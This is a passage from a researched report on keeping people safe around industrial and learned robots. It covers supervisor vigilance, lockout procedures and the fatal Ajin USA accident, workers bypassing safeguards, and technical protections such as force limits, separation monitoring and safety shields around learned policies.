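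The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Better testing may therefore make supervision less effective. Suppose, for illustration, that better testing cuts an arm's dangerous movements from one in 100 hours to one in 1,000, and the supervisor, who now sees very few, stops half of them instead of nine in ten. The movements she fails to stop fall from one in 1,000 hours to one in 2,000. The robot alone is ten times safer, but the robot and supervisor together are only twice as safe. A firm therefore cannot measure *s* while a robot is new and has many faults, then assume the same value two years later.

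### Alerts, rotation and a second person

An alert can bring back a supervisor's attention if it comes early enough. In Volvo's simulation, the standard car's collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. The operator's actual warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react to the earlier warning and then braked as hard as the road allowed would still have reached the crossing point, but at around 12 mph instead of 39.

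An alert from the same software that controls the robot has a more basic weakness, because it will not sound if the software has not recognised the person. The Volvo warning would have come from a separate system. Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore alerts, and they were the reason Uber suppressed its car's reactions.

Another kind of alert responds to the operator's behaviour. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it installed a camera system that detects when the operator has looked away from the road for several seconds, alerts the operator at once and reports the lapse to a supervisor. The system doesn't depend on the driving software recognising a hazard, but it can't detect an operator who is looking at the road while thinking about something else. The NTSB judged that bringing back a second operator alongside this system "begins to address" the weaknesses in oversight,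 but gave no figure for how much either measure reduces the risk.

A second supervisor can notice a hazard that the first has missed, and remind the first of their job. If each supervisor independently misses 34% of dangerous moments, both will miss about 12% of them. Their misses are unlikely to be independent, since the supervisors can talk to each other and each may rely on the other to watch. Parasuraman and Manzey found that over-reliance on automated advice can affect teams as well as individuals.

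Vigilance research gives some support to rotating supervisors. If attention fades within half an hour, a two-hour shift at the fence is too long. But rotation would probably not have helped in Tempe. The operator had been on the road for less than 40 minutes, investigators ruled out fatigue, and the video shows her turning repeatedly to something in the centre console before the car had left Uber's premises.

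A firm can also test its supervisors with unannounced drills, for example by sliding a mannequin towards the arm to see whether anyone stops the robot. Outside reviewers advised Uber to make unannounced checks on its operators. Drills give supervisors something to look out for and let the firm estimate how often they miss a hazard. If supervisors pass 20 drills out of 20, the calculation used earlier for test records puts the upper limit on their miss rate at about 14%. This is weak evidence, and lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 drills without a miss. Standards for safety systems also limit how much risk reduction engineers may credit to a person.

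### One supervisor for several robots

Watching several robots takes longer even for someone who never gets bored. Suppose a supervisor looks at each of *N* robots for *g* seconds in turn. If one of them starts to do something dangerous at a random moment, the average wait until he is looking at it is

(N − 1)² × g / 2N

If a supervisor looks at each robot in turn for two seconds, the average delay before he sees a problem is 1.3 seconds with three robots, 3.2 with five and 6.1 with eight. Reacting takes another 1.5 seconds. A good supervisor would be quicker because he would notice sudden movement in the corner of his eye, but he would be slower if he had to walk round a pillar to see one of the robots.

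*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large experiment with robot fleets, in which Google DeepMind used 53 robots in four Google office buildings over seven months, with more than 20 running at once at the busiest times. Each robot was an arm on a wheeled base, and it worked in offices, kitchens and cafeterias where people also moved about. A language model generated possible tasks from descriptions of the scene. The robot then carried them out using a fixed script for picking things up or a learned policy, or a person steered it remotely.

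The safety rules required at least one person to supervise the robots and keep them all in sight, unless a barrier closed off the area. One person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones, which were easier to watch because they covered less space. The robots also paused automatically when the force on a joint exceeded a limit, and a person could disengage any of them immediately with a physical emergency stop. Staff removed objects that a robot could not handle safely.

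A line-of-sight rule is easy to check and excludes the worst cases, such as a robot working alone round a corner. It ensures that supervisors can see each robot, but not that they are looking at it. The same people also steered robots by hand, and Ahn and colleagues prioritised keeping that going, even if it meant helping the autonomous robots less often. Someone guiding one gripper towards a cup can't properly watch four other robots. Hand steering accounted for only about 4% of the 77,000 recorded attempts, so supervisors may not often have been distracted in this way. If the stop button is on the robot itself, a supervisor 5 metres away would also need about three seconds to walk there.

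The Google robots were light-duty machines with force limits, and the language model's instructions included a rule against lifting anything heavier than a book, so the supervisor was one of several protections. One person to five robots seems a reasonable ratio for these machines in a kitchen, but it is no guide to how many palletisers one person can safely supervise.

### Robots that ask for help

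Supervision can be much easier if a robot requests approval before it moves. While the robot waits, the supervisor is under little time pressure and knows which robot needs attention and what action it has planned.

In AutoRT, a language model proposed tasks, and a second step sorted them into those for a script, those for a learned policy, those for a person to take over, and those to reject. Ahn and colleagues checked 259 proposed tasks from 64 scenes and judged 31 of them unsafe or infeasible. The sorting step rejected 17 of the 31 and let 14 through. The system had generated all 14 for people to perform by steering the robot, and those people refused them.

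The human check worked well, but the person was already at the controls, had only one proposed task to review and had no time limit. A supervisor who has to catch a bad movement halfway through has none of these advantages, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would do.

A robot can ask its supervisor only when its software registers doubt, so it would not ask about the crouching man in the brown jacket, who scores 0.993 as a box. Lowering the threshold for asking catches more doubtful cases but also produces more requests about harmless ones. If the picking cell asks 200 times a day and the answer is always yes, the supervisor will soon become complacent and press "yes" without looking at the picture.

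### The supervisory function in EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a supervisory function for "autonomous mobile machinery", which would include many driverless forklifts but not an arm bolted to the floor. A supervisor monitors the machine remotely, though not necessarily continuously, using a device to receive information and alerts and to give the machine a few orders.

Where such a function is relevant, it has to meet these requirements:

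- The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- These orders work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational.
- The information gives a complete and accurate view of how the machine is working, moving and positioning itself.
- The machine alerts the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.
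- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine cannot operate.

Several of these requirements match the conditions for effective supervision, especially seeing the hazard, knowing what the machine is doing and having a way to stop it. The duty to alert people to *impending* danger matters most for the time budget, but it sets no minimum warning time, and an alert 0.2 seconds before a collision would come too late to be useful. Read literally, the visibility condition also applies to the stop command, so a supervisor whose camera picture freezes might be unable to stop the machine remotely.

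The supervisor can watch only some of the time because the regulation does not rely on supervision for basic protection. The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while it carries out a supervisor's orders. The machine must also work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or both if the risk assessment requires it. A driverless forklift that meets someone between two racks must therefore detect the person and respond safely even while its supervisor is looking at another screen.

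## Operating procedures and whether people follow them

The fourth premise of the argument for procedures was that people follow them, including during faults and repairs. While the picking cell runs normally, its fence protects everyone outside. When a carton jams, someone has to open the gate and go in, and her safety then depends largely on what she and her colleagues do. It makes little difference whether the camera model retrains nightly or has stayed the same for years, because a powered arm can kill her either way.

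### The procedures of a robot cell

The people who run a cell need a procedure for each of these tasks:

| Task | What a typical procedure requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Stop the robot before opening the gate | Someone follows a colleague in and assumes she has dealt with the power |
| Clearing a jam | Lock out before touching the carton | Freeing the carton takes ten seconds and the lockout takes minutes |
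| Cleaning | Lock out before wiping sensors | Wiping a sensor gives a live robot the signal it was waiting for |
| Programming | Run the arm slowly with the enabling switch in hand | A colleague stands inside without a switch |
| Restart | Check that the cell is empty, then reset from outside | A pallet hides someone |
| Shift handover | The incoming technician adds a lock before the outgoing one removes hers | The day shift goes home with the key |

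Technicians need the robot powered on to program it, and often to find faults. A technician who wants to know why the gripper drops boxes may need to stand inside the robot's enclosure and watch it drop one, but she can't if the power must be off whenever anyone is inside. If the robot has no safe mode for this work, she has to either break the rule or leave the fault unfixed.

### One lockout, step by step

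Suppose the picking arm has stopped with a crushed carton under its gripper. A careful lockout has seven steps, and each can go wrong.

1. The technician tells the shift leader that she is going in. If he is at lunch, the person covering for him may not hear about it.
2. She stops the robot at its panel. It is easy to leave this out, because a robot that is waiting for a signal already looks stopped.
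3. She turns off the main power switch and closes the air valve. If the conveyor has its own supply, it stays live.
4. She hangs her own padlock on the switch and the valve and keeps the only key. If she has left her lock in the workshop, she may rely on a colleague's.
5. She releases stored energy. Compressed air in the hoses can still move the gripper, and a raised arm can sag.
6. She presses start to check that nothing moves. The check can pass for the wrong reason, for example because the open gate blocks the start command while the power is still on.
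7. When she has finished, she checks for tools and people, removes her lock and restores the power. If she forgets the lock and goes home, somebody on the next shift may cut it off without knowing why it was there.

Everyone who enters adds their own lock to the power switch. If three people enter, the switch carries three locks, and the power cannot come back on until the last person has left, so nobody has to remember how many went in. Once a technician's lock is on, it protects her without anyone having to make a decision, as a fence would, but she has to decide to put it on at every entry.

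### Deaths and injuries in the records

Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a federal census of fatal workplace injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided". He then read the accident descriptions and confirmed 41 deaths that involved a robot.

| Feature of the accident | Deaths (out of 41) |
|---|---|
| The robot was stationary, like an arm bolted to the floor | 34 |
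| The robot touched the person while moving under its own power | 32 |
| Someone was doing maintenance on the robot | at least 24 |
| The maintenance was unjamming, sensor cleaning or troubleshooting | at least 12 |

At least 59% of the deaths happened during maintenance. The true share is probably higher, because many early descriptions were short. Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 descriptions up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that. Layne thinks this difference may simply reflect better records. He also expects that his keywords missed some deaths, since a description might say "manipulator" instead of "robot".

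These figures do not show how dangerous maintenance is per hour, because nobody records how long people spend on it. If maintenance makes up a share *m* of the time that people spend within reach of robots, an hour of maintenance is

(24/m) / (17/(1 − m))

times as deadly as any other hour. If *m* is 10%, maintenance is about 13 times as deadly. If it is 80%, maintenance is only about a third as deadly, and the high count merely reflects where people spend their time. For a fenced robot, *m* may well be high, since maintenance is the main reason to go in.

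The counts also leave out entries in which someone skipped lockout and nothing happened, and those in which a lock prevented a death. They do not show how many of the 24 victims had skipped lockout, although the robot still had power in every official investigation that Layne describes. Fences help little when people enter on purpose. CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985), about what officials then believed was the country's first death from a robot, judged that the protection around the machine was probably less effective against deliberate entry than against unintentional entry.

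The number of deaths hardly changed over the 26 years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot may therefore have fallen, but worldwide installations are a poor measure of how many robots Americans worked beside.

Nonfatal injuries differ from fatal ones. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* sorted the descriptions in US severe injury reports by task, trigger and contributing factors. It recommended guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual limbs, and measures to limit finger amputations after contact. Like Layne, it found that the descriptions were not detailed enough and recommended more structured ones.

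*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, or about 34 a year. Of these, 355 were in manufacturing. The yearly figures need some caution, because the study lists 2007, which is outside this period, as the year with the fewest accidents. It also cites a finding that Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as OECD countries, but without the number of robots or the hours worked beside them, this does not show that a Korean robot is more dangerous.

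### The death of Regina Elsea

Regina Elsea, 20, had worked for about three months as a machine operator at Ajin USA, a car parts manufacturer in Cusseta, Alabama. She was a temporary worker, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016). On 18 June 2016, a robot arm crushed her against another machine, and she died the next morning. OSHRC's *JOON, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a judge's decision at the US commission that hears disputes over workplace safety citations, reconstructs what happened from security camera footage, testimony and the company's emails.

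Ajin had a written lockout procedure with seven steps and photographs of the controls. Employees had to put the robots on hold, switch them to manual mode and open the rear gate, which cut off the robots through an interlock. Everyone who went in then had to hang a personal lock on the gate so that it could not close. Employees also had to check that nobody's lock was missing.

The camera recorded for 71 minutes. None of the people in this table put a lock on a gate.

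| Time in the recording (minutes and seconds) | What the camera shows |
|---|---|
| 45:55 | Elsea walks past a supervisor and enters a cell |
| 50:05 | Another employee enters a cell |
| 50:29 | Elsea enters a different cell from the front |
| 53:25 | A team leader enters a cell |
| 60:00 | Employees and the assembly manager gather at a cell where a machine has stopped, and go in through the front gate |
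| 60:54 | The supervisor follows them |
| 61:21 | Elsea goes in, and the arm strikes her as she stands half a metre from the supervisor |

The machine had stopped because of a sensor fault. Dust from welding often settled on the sensors, and operators wiped it off by hand. Some sensors could be reached from the front of the cell, where a light curtain protected the operators, but the faulty one could not.

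The supervisor told the court, "When I walked up to the machine I assumed that it was locked out." He agreed that a single lock on the open gate would have kept the arm from moving. People who assume that somebody else has locked out the machine are not acting independently, and each extra person can make that assumption more comfortable. If four people did act independently, and each locked out nine times in ten, all four would forget only once in 10,000 joint entries.

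Operators routinely skipped lockout. One testified that changing a welding tip took three or four minutes with lockout and one or two without. Another changed four or five tips a day and went in through whichever gate was closer. If skipping lockout saved two minutes per entry, an operator who went in five times a day would save ten minutes a day, or about one working week a year.

Managers knew that employees were bypassing lockout. The general manager for human resources warned about it by email in October 2014 and said that some managers condoned it. The safety manager called it "an ongoing issue" in November 2015, and wrote in May 2016, six weeks before the accident, that nobody was strictly enforcing the rule.

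A government inspector had walked through the plant that March and seen no lockout violations. An operator later explained that people in her building had heard he was coming, scrambled to find their protective equipment and were on their best behaviour. His visit was therefore weak evidence of how people worked on an ordinary Saturday in June.

In 2020, Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the lockout standard. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, the court imposed the maximum fine of $500,000, restitution of $1 million and three years of probation. The judge at the safety commission later upheld most of the contested citations but dismissed one that accused Ajin of not providing locks, because the evidence was unclear. Most of the employees inspectors interviewed had said they had no lock, but company records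 showed that some had signed for one, and one operator remembered sharing a lock with a colleague during a shortage. Sharing defeats the purpose of personal locks, because removing a shared lock does not confirm that both people are out.

### The rule that the victim broke

Ajin's plea agreement accurately states that Elsea broke a safety rule, but so did everyone else in the cell. Officials gave the same explanation in July 2022, after a chess-playing robot arm in Moscow broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The president of the Moscow Chess Federation said the boy had rushed when he should have given the robot time to respond (The Moscow Times, 2022). Another chess official, Sergei Smagin, said the boy had probably broken the safety rules "in time trouble" without noticing.

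That phrase weakens the accusation somewhat. Chess players who are short of time move quickly, because they lose if the clock runs out. The game thus gave a seven-year-old a strong reason to break the rule at the moment when it mattered. Monash Lens' *A robot breaks a seven-year-old’s finger* (2022) attributes the problem to the machine, arguing that designers build robots for predictable situations and that the robots cope poorly with unexpected events. But designers should expect a child to move too soon in a chess game.

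*Russian Chess Robot Breaks Its Seven-Year-Old Opponent's Finger During A Match* (All That's Interesting) reports that Smagin also called the robot "absolutely safe" and added that children apparently need to be warned. Both statements can be true only if "safe" means safe for anyone who always waits. The federation's president was more critical and said the operators had apparently overlooked some flaws. The Washington Times (2022) reports that people needed about 15 seconds to pull the finger free. A limit on the gripper's force, or an immediate release, would have helped equally whether or not the child had followed the rule.

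Smagin defended the robot by saying it had played for 15 years without such an incident. This is some evidence of safety, but it would be stronger with the number of games played and how often players had moved early without injury.

Adults break rules just as predictably. Operators at Ajin worked welding presses with a foot pedal. OSHRC records that in 2012, 2013 and 2014, three operators each reached in to push away a surplus nut, pressed the pedal by accident and injured a hand or finger. They had been trained to take the part out first. The supervisor testified that such injuries were not foreseeable, although he knew of all three. He also accepted that the rule made employees responsible for not getting injured.

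If the victim broke a rule, the rule existed but did not work that time. To judge whether the procedure was a reasonable protection, investigators also need to know how often other people break the same rule and whether anything else would have prevented the injury.

### How often people defeat safeguards

Very few firms count skipped lockouts. A related violation is defeating a safeguard, which workers sometimes do, for example, by taping a spare key into a gate switch so that the machine runs with the gate open. The German researchers Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, tried to estimate how common this was in metalworking plants and to find out why people did it.

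The first of two questionnaires asked for general estimates and got 940 replies, about 65% of them from safety inspectors and safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that almost 37% of safeguards were out of action, temporarily or permanently. According to the full German report, available from DGUV, the safety specialists who worked inside the plants estimated just under a third. Respondents also thought that firms tolerated defeated safeguards in about one plant in three.

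The 37% is an average of opinions, and nobody had counted the devices, yet KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) presents it as something the study "has shown". Inspectors filled in the second questionnaire, which dealt with real machines, whenever they found a defeated safeguard or employees told them of one, 202 times in all. It can explain why people defeat safeguards but not how often, because the inspectors left out machines whose safeguards were intact.

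DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* reports a later survey, from 2020 to 2022, of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that 27.2% of machines had a defeated safeguard. On 17.2% of machines, people defeated it only for certain tasks, and on the other 10% permanently. A permanent defeat is especially dangerous because people who don't know about it will trust the safeguard. Of the respondents, 57% thought tampering had become rarer over ten years. The 27.2% is lower than the earlier survey's 37%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the first survey asked about safeguards in metalworking and the second about machines in many industries. The respondents to the second survey may also not be typical, because the organisers recruited them through trade fairs, seminars and social media.

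The later survey matches the accident records on when people take the risk. Respondents named finding and clearing faults (63%), setting up (52%) and repair (51%) among the tasks that most often lead people to defeat safeguards. Around 45% said people often or constantly defeated movable guards, such as interlocked gates, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

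### Why procedures drift

A firm can start with a good procedure that everybody follows and end up, without any decision to abandon it, with one that hardly anyone does. The main reason is that a shortcut usually works. Suppose, for illustration, that entering a cell without lockout carries a one in 100,000 chance of serious injury. An operator who does it five times a day, 250 days a year, takes this risk 12,500 times in ten years. Her chance of getting through all of them unhurt is

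(1 − 0.00001)¹²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 88%

An operator who has taken the shortcut for ten years will most likely conclude from experience that it is safe, but a plant with 200 such operators can expect two or three serious injuries every year. One operator's experience is therefore a poor guide to the risk, and new employees learn mostly from individual coworkers.

Meanwhile, the drawback of following the rule is certain and immediate. The first German questionnaire included an open question about why people defeat safeguards, and 43% of the answers concerned time: 22% mentioned working faster, 14% time or performance pressure and 7% higher output. At Ajin, the line could run during the two minutes that an operator saved.

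Awkward design makes safety procedures harder to follow. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, attributes most tampering to a poor protective concept, in which safeguards make setting up, cleaning or fault-finding difficult or even impossible. On this view, a worker who defeats a gate switch is often trying to do a task that the designer failed to allow for. KANBrief similarly attributes tampering to machines that offer no safe way to set them up or troubleshoot them. More discipline would not help much with such machines, because a technician who obeyed the rule could not finish the job.

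Rare faults cause trouble because nobody has practised for them and the written steps may not cover them. Layne mentions a worker who had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools left behind after recent maintenance when the moulding machine started a cycle. Few procedures would list searching for tools as a task, and the person doing it may not think of it as work that needs a lockout.

Contractors and agency staff bring habits from other sites or pick up the ones they find. Ajin filled about 150 of its more than 600 positions through agencies. One operator there testified that a colleague had shown her the job and that she got her own lock only about four months later. In the later German survey, 21% of respondents said that a machine manufacturer's employees had defeated safeguards on their site, mostly while assembling the machine or starting it up. In several cases, the machine arrived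 with a spare actuator for holding a gate switch closed. Operators can hardly be expected to leave safeguards alone when the manufacturer's own staff defeat them.

Finally, supervisors teach people which rules matter. In the 15 minutes before the arm struck Elsea, employees entered cells without lockout at least five times in front of supervisors, and supervisors themselves did so twice. The supervisors did not object to the employees' entries. The judge remarked on how normal it all looked, with nobody hesitating or glancing round to see who was watching.

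### Where procedures hold

Even so, people seem able to follow procedures. Ajin's employees could evidently keep to the rules when they expected an inspector, and one operator said she had locked out most of the time. The best available evidence that management makes a difference comes from the later German survey, which compared firms where a supervisor knew about a defeated safeguard with firms where respondents ruled this out.

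| | A supervisor knew | No supervisor knew |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a defeated safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a permanently defeated safeguard | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Firms that had had an accident because of one | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV takes this as proof of the "massive" influence of managers. The influence is plausible, but the table may exaggerate it. When people tamper with more machines, a supervisor is more likely to find out about at least one, so the pattern can appear even if supervisors have no effect on tampering. One person also answered all the questions about each firm, and a respondent with a low opinion of the management may have given pessimistic estimates throughout.

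Safeguards had been defeated on 23.1% of machines in large firms and 37.1% in small ones. Large firms were also more likely to consider tampering when buying a machine (65% against 34%). This may partly explain the difference, because a buyer who asks how technicians will clear a jam can reject a machine that gives them no safe way to do it. However, large firms also differ in many other ways, such as having full-time safety staff.

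Respondents recommended both technical and organisational measures. The most popular was intelligent safeguards (72%), such as controls that detect tampering, followed by a clear commitment against tampering from senior management (67%). About 49% wanted management to react more severely to violations, and 42% wanted safeguards that were easier to use. These are opinions about what works, though they come from people who deal with the problem regularly.

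Ajin's sentence shows what the court thought was needed to get people to follow a procedure. The safety plan required a full review of the lockout procedure, weekly inspections, an outside auditor and a way for employees to report concerns anonymously. The last two directly address failures in the Elsea case. Managers could ignore the safety manager's warnings, but they would find it harder to ignore an auditor who answers to a court. Anonymous reporting also lets a temporary worker raise a concern when she would not dare to correct her supervisor.

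Punishing people for breaking procedures needs more care. Ajin dismissed one operator after the accident for entering a cell without locking out. If a firm tolerates a shortcut for two years and punishes it only after someone dies, employees may learn mainly to hide it. It is more useful for a supervisor to stop the first person who enters without a lock and ask what made using it inconvenient. If the lock hangs at the rear gate and the fault is at the front, the firm can put a locking point at the front.

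A firm that wants to rely on lockout also has to measure how often people use it, and announced inspections are not a suitable way to do that. Ajin could have used its security camera. An ordinary hour of recordings would probably have shown several people entering without locks. If a firm checks 300 entries from randomly chosen hours and finds a lock every time, the calculation used earlier for test records puts the upper limit on skipped lockouts at about 1%. Even with that very good result, a cell with five entries a day could still have up to about a dozen entries a year in which nothing prevents the arm from moving.

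## Technical safeguards and their dependence on procedures

If technicians skip lockout once in every hundred entries to a robot cell, someone will eventually stand beside an arm that still has power. Whether it injures them then depends on the machine. The skipped lockout causes no injury on that occasion if opening the gate has already stopped the motors, or if the arm moves too slowly and with too little force to hurt anyone. This is true whether the arm follows an engineer's program, a frozen model or a model that retrained overnight.

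### Fences, gates and limits on movement

A fence keeps people out of reach of the arm, the gripper and whatever the gripper holds. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, class a fence as an "intrinsic" measure because it needs no control equipment. An interlocked gate needs control equipment, so it is a "functional" measure. Opening the gate interrupts an electrical circuit, which stops the arm. A severed cable interrupts the same circuit, so that fault also stops the arm instead of leaving it running behind an unguarded gate.

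The picking arm still needs 0.6 seconds to stop from 2 metres per second (0.2 to react and 0.4 to brake). A person walking through the gate at 1.6 metres per second covers almost a metre in that time, so the gate has to stand at least that far from the arm's reach, plus some extra distance for an outstretched hand. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for such distances, also multiplies approach speed by stopping time and adds allowances, according to the trade publication Motion and Mechatronics. The result may never be less than 100 millimetres. In a cramped cell, a bolt can instead keep the gate shut until the arm has stopped.

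Workspace limits keep the arm out of places where people may be. Mechanical stops, solid blocks on a joint, do this even if the software fails. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* lists them first among the ways to restrict an arm so that a fault does no damage. A safety controller can also read the joint angles and cut the power at a boundary, but the arm moves past the boundary before it stops. At 2 metres per second the picking arm needs 0.8 metres to stop, so the boundary has to be at least that far from anyone it protects. At 0.25 metres per second the arm needs only about 6 centimetres, which is one reason to limit speed as well.

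### Force limiting

Force limiting lets the arm touch people but keeps the contact too weak to injure them. A light arm with soft surfaces helps, and many arms also stop when their motors meet unexpected resistance. However, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that this reaction comes too late to soften the first blow much and mainly limits how hard the arm goes on pressing. The first blow is harmless only if the arm is already moving slowly when it touches someone.

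How slow depends on the energy of the moving arm,

E = ½mv²

where *m* is the mass that takes part in the collision and *v* its speed. It also depends on whether the person can give way. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which the safe force was up to 20 times higher for a body part that could move freely than for one that the robot clamped against something. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, accordingly allow their robot 0.265 joules when it strikes a free hand but only 0.014 joules when it could clamp the hand. With a mass of 4 kilograms, the highest permitted speed, v = √(2E/m), is 0.36 metres per second for the free hand and 0.08 for the clamped one. An arm can be harmless over the middle of a table and still injure a hand at the same speed beside a steel post.

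Thumm and colleagues also criticise a rule in ISO's robot standard that treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. At that speed, a colliding mass of 100 kilograms has 3.1 joules of energy, nearly twelve times the limit for the free hand. They add that the rule suits only blunt robots. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that the tool, the load or the process is often a greater threat than the robot itself. If a force-limited arm carries a sheet of glass, the force limit must be safe for contact with the edge of the glass.

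### Separation monitoring

Separation monitoring slows or stops the arm before a person can reach it. The monitoring system stands outside the robot, as Marvel and Norcross explain in their guide to the method, and tracks how far away people are. The controller compares this distance with the protective separation distance, the shortest one at which the arm can still stop in time. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, ISO's specification for robots that work alongside people:

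S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | How far the person walks before the arm stands still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.80 m |
| Sᵣ | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
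| Sₛ | How far the arm moves while braking | 0.20 m |
| C, Z_d and Z_r | How far a hand can intrude before the sensor registers it, plus errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.25 m together |
| S | Protective separation distance | 1.35 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total, so a slower arm helps mainly because it stops sooner. If the same arm moves at 0.25 metres per second, it brakes in 0.1 seconds and the distance shrinks to about 0.61 metres. The controller can therefore slow the arm as someone approaches and keep it working, instead of stopping it whenever someone comes within 1.35 metres.

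The formula assumes that people move at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. For someone running at 3 metres per second, the required distance would be 2.05 metres. Unless the engineers allow for that, the safeguard still depends on a rule against running.

### A safety controller above a learned one

Separation monitoring is simple when the arm follows a stored path. If a learned policy chooses the movements, nobody knows beforehand where the arm will be in half a second. Thumm and colleagues deal with this by placing an independent safety controller, which they call a shield, between the policy and the motors. In every control cycle, it works as follows:

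1. The policy proposes a movement.
2. The shield takes the next small part of that movement and adds a complete stop to the end of it.
3. It calculates everywhere the arm could be until it stands still, and everywhere each part of the person's body could be, given the person's measured position and a maximum speed.
4. If the two regions do not overlap, or if the arm would be slow enough on contact, the arm makes the movement. Otherwise, it carries out the stop that the shield verified in the previous cycle.

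Every movement that the shield allows comes with a verified stop, so an arm that starts in a safe state always has a safe way to stop. This would hold even if the policy chose its movements at random.

Römer and colleagues tested a shield of this kind on a real robot arm with frozen policies, each trained on 50 demonstrations per task. The tasks were to sort blocks while a person removed some of them, take blocks from a person's hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Each policy attempted a task 30 times with the shield and 30 times without it.

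| Task and policy | Success without shield | Success with shield | Time in an unsafe state without shield | Time in an unsafe state with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 77% | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| Taking a block from a hand | 100% | 97% | 32% | 0% |
| Taking a block from a hand, second policy | 77% | 80% | 41% | 0% |
| Feeding | 63% | 63% | 85% | 0% |

On average, the unshielded arm was in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and every unshielded attempt included at least one such moment. A state counted as unsafe if the arm and the person could have collided with too much energy, given how each might have moved next, whether or not they did collide.

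The shield hardly affected success because it only slows the arm along the path that the policy chose. When a different filter steered the arm away from the person, the robot finished only 43% of its sorting attempts, because it often ended up in positions that the demonstrations had not covered. People are more likely to switch off a safeguard that disrupts the work, so this affects safety as well as output.

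The 120 attempts without a violation are weak evidence by themselves. Most of the confidence in the shield comes from the reasoning behind it, which assumes that the person's position is known to within a fixed error. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system to meet this condition in their experiments. In a warehouse, a pallet may hide someone from the sensor, and the shield would then check the arm's movement against the wrong position or fail to account for the person at all.

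Other filters have reduced violations without eliminating them. In *CarryOn* (2026), a robot that had learned to move a carrot on a clear table never succeeded without contact in 20 attempts once the experimenters added an obstacle. With a shield, it succeeded in all 20. On a benchmark, however, one shielded policy still committed violations in 17.2% of episodes and another in 26.1%. Further training on 19,664 safe demonstrations did worse than the shield, leaving another policy with violations in 52.6% of episodes. *SAGE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for robots trained by reinforcement learning. A safety filter cut steps with collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, and *SAGE* links the remaining collisions to the filter's reliance on a predictive model.

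### When the learned model is the safety function

A shield can limit the movements of a policy that it treats as a black box, but it needs to know where people are. If a neural network supplies that information, the network is part of the safety function. Suppose a safeguard fails for ordinary reasons, such as a faulty switch, with probability *q*, and the network misses a person with probability *m*. For each dangerous approach, the chance that the person is unprotected is

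- at most *q* if the learned model only chooses the arm's movements
- about *q* + *m* if the learned model detects the person.

With *q* at 1 in 1,000 and *m* at 1 in 100, the first figure is 1 in 1,000 and the second is about 11 in 1,000. A poorly performing task model cannot raise the first figure, but it can drop more boxes, which brings people into the cell more often. The second figure depends mostly on the network, so the firm has to prove how rarely the network misses people. By the 3/n calculation, the firm would need about 3,000 independent entries without a miss to support a claim of even 1 miss in 1,000.

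*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) tested four networks for this purpose. A robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked nearby and a depth camera recorded the scene. The controller slowed the arm whenever the person came too close. Bricher and Müller measured the longest delay between an event and the arm reaching its reduced speed, and compared the networks' position estimates with those of a motion-capture system.

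| What the network returns | Longest delay | How far a person walks meanwhile | Estimated limit of position error, in the worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rectangle around the person | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 0.77 m |
| The person's outline | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 0.42 m |
| The positions of the joints | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 0.21 m |
| The outline of each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 0.15 m |

The network with the smallest position error was also the slowest. While it processed its input and the arm slowed down, a person could walk 1.30 metres, almost the whole separation distance in the earlier example.

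These figures leave less safety margin than they appear to. Each delay is the longest in five minutes of measurements, and a longer one could easily occur in a year of production. Each error limit is the average error plus one standard deviation, so about one in six errors would exceed it if errors were normally distributed. A distance calculation also cannot compensate when the network misses a person entirely, which happened in some poses.

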